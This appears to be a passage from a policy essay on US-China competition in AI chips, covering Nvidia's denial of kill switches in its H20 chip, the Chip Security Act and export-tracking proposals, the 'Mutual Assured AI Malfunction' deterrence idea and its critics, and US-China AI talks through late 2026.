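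Nvidia denied that its chips had any such functions. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement in English and Chinese titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden switch would help hackers and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the American government a way to read messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in it, and the project failed.

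Eight days after Nvidia's statement, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers containing advanced chips, to catch smugglers. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers rather than in the chips, so the report did not contradict Nvidia, but it gave Chinese officials another reason to distrust American hardware.

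The Chinese regulator published no evidence that the H20 had a shutdown function, and the accusation helped Huawei by discouraging companies from buying a competing chip. The fear was still reasonable, because an off switch would let the United States disable chips that China had already bought, which an embargo cannot do. A location check does not shut anything down, but it needs a key and firmware that the manufacturer controls. A buyer who cannot inspect the firmware has to trust the manufacturer that it does nothing else.

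American legislators needed to ensure that chips stayed where they had been sold, and Chinese officials needed to ensure that a foreign government could not control the chips they had paid for. A chip function that both sides had designed and tested might have satisfied them. Instead, China bought fewer H20s, and a country that uses its own chips no longer has to worry that a foreign government will switch them off.

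### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The bill has become less demanding since 2025. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. It would also let the department choose audits at the buyer's site instead of electronic location checks. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic". Inspectors who arrive on a predictable date give a smuggler time to bring back the missing chips or borrow replacements, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice.

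The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that month, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, had already developed optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking.

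The tracking requirement is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, names the Chip Security Act as one of three chip measures in the text that negotiators released on 8 December. The others are the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and a softened MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on the bill in the week of 8 December. As of 9 December, none of the three measures had become law.

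The Chip Security Act would do little to verify the chips China makes for itself, but if it reduced smuggling, it would remove one of the largest errors in outside estimates of China's computing power. However, it would also write into law the tracking that Chinese regulators complained about, so China would find it harder to accept any future offer to buy American chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

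If verification fails, rivals might still restrain each other by threat. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that they already do. According to the paper, if a state came close to overwhelming superiority in AI, its rivals would be frightened enough to sabotage its project first. Every state can expect this, so none should try to gain such superiority. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

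The threatened measures escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying, then covertly degrade training runs through hackers or insiders, then openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb it only as a last resort. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends telling rivals in advance what these steps are, building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allowing some mutual inspection.

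Nuclear deterrence works by the threat of retaliation, but MAIM works mainly by denial, since the rival has to notice the project and stop it in time. A small calculation shows why this is demanding. Let G be what a state would gain from AI dominance, L what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the attempt, and c the chance that the rival stops it. The state is deterred if

c × L > (1 − c) × G, which is the same as c > G ÷ (G + L).

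If the loss is a tenth of the prize, c must be above 0.91. A rival with a 95% chance of noticing the project and a 96% chance of stopping it once noticed has a c of 0.912 (0.95 × 0.96), which is just enough. If separate chip industries cut the chance of noticing to 80%, c falls to 0.77, and the threatened loss would have to be about 30% of the prize. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a rival less likely to notice the project has to threaten a larger loss.

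A split also removes some milder means of sabotage. While China depends on foreign chips and machines, the United States can slow an alarming project by stopping deliveries or withholding spare parts, and could perhaps tamper with equipment, as it did with Soviet purchases. Against a self-sufficient China, it would have to use hacking, insiders or missiles. China would also lose options if the United States no longer needed Chinese minerals and Taiwan's factories. The same paper urges the United States to make AI chips at home, which would protect the American supply but leave China with fewer ways short of an attack to slow American AI.

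### What critics and history say about preventive attack

Critics have focused on whether states could follow each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this would be much harder than the original paper supposes. Counting chips and buildings would not have revealed how good DeepSeek's model was before its release. A state might therefore miss the project it ought to stop, or attack one that posed no special danger. RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence more generally. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a bid for AI dominance may look like ordinary commercial research until a late stage.

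*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja, defends the idea by arguing that deterrence does not require perfect information. A government planning a secret project cannot be sure that it will stay secret, because hundreds of people would work on it, and spies can recruit them or break into their phones and computers. This argument is reasonable for large projects but weaker for the final stage, when a laboratory might go from a worrying result to a decisive one within weeks, while a foreign government was still arguing about what its spies had found.

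Nuclear history gives mixed evidence on whether states would carry out the threat. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking or sabotaging China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about it, but did nothing before China's first test. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then greatly expanded its weapons work in secret. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. After American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors, who could no longer verify how much enriched uranium it had.

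In these cases the attackers struck countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union never bombed each other's nuclear plants. The attacks also made the targets more secretive. An American strike on a Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war for a delay of perhaps a year or two. Burdette and Demelash, in RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), relate the pressure to attack to how large a shift in power leaders expect from AI and whether they think force could prevent it. A separate Chinese chip industry makes a large shift in China's favour more plausible, but it also makes an attack less useful, since China could make its own replacements for the lost chips.

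Covert sabotage is more likely than bombing, but it can be confused with an accident. AI training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and data centres lose power, so a government that expects sabotage may blame its rival for such a failure and retaliate.

### Why separate industries might make agreement easier

A split could plausibly help arms control, because a country that is far ahead has little interest in limits. The United States held a large lead in long-range missiles for most of the 1960s, and the two governments agreed to freeze the number of launchers only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. Similarly, after agreeing with Xi in September 2026 to set up a system for AI alerts, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If China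 had its own chip supply, the United States would find it harder to stay ahead and would have more to gain from a limit on both countries.

China could also negotiate more freely. With its own supply of chips, it would have less reason to hide its computers for fear of American sanctions, as it seems to have done with its supercomputers. It could accept inspections as an equal rather than as a condition for receiving chips. Inspections also don't require a shared supply chain, since American inspectors monitored the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk without one.

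The argument has two weak points. First, China is far from equality in chips, since it has a small share of the world's AI computing power and still lacks EUV machines. Second, rivals that become equal may race harder, because each can hope to pull ahead. The 1972 agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and the United States and the Soviet Union soon deployed thousands more warheads. A split would probably make American leaders more willing to consider limits eventually, but well before the two countries were close to equal, it would remove the information that a shared supply chain provides.

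### What official talks have produced

The United States and China have talked about AI but have not agreed to limit it. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration took up AI in its trade negotiations with China. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade talks, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026.

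At that summit the governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as having no major breakthroughs.

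Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The incident channel could help a government decide whether an accident or an attack caused a data centre to fail. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

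Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would be very hard to verify, because an inspector could not tell from a weapon's software whether an officer would consider its advice or approve it without thought.

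Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to write an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese government uses the phrase more broadly than nuclear strategists do, and includes trade and policing as well as arms. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

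None of the published commitments limits computing power or provides for chip counts or inspections. The United States had tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said American laboratories' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of the tariff truce.
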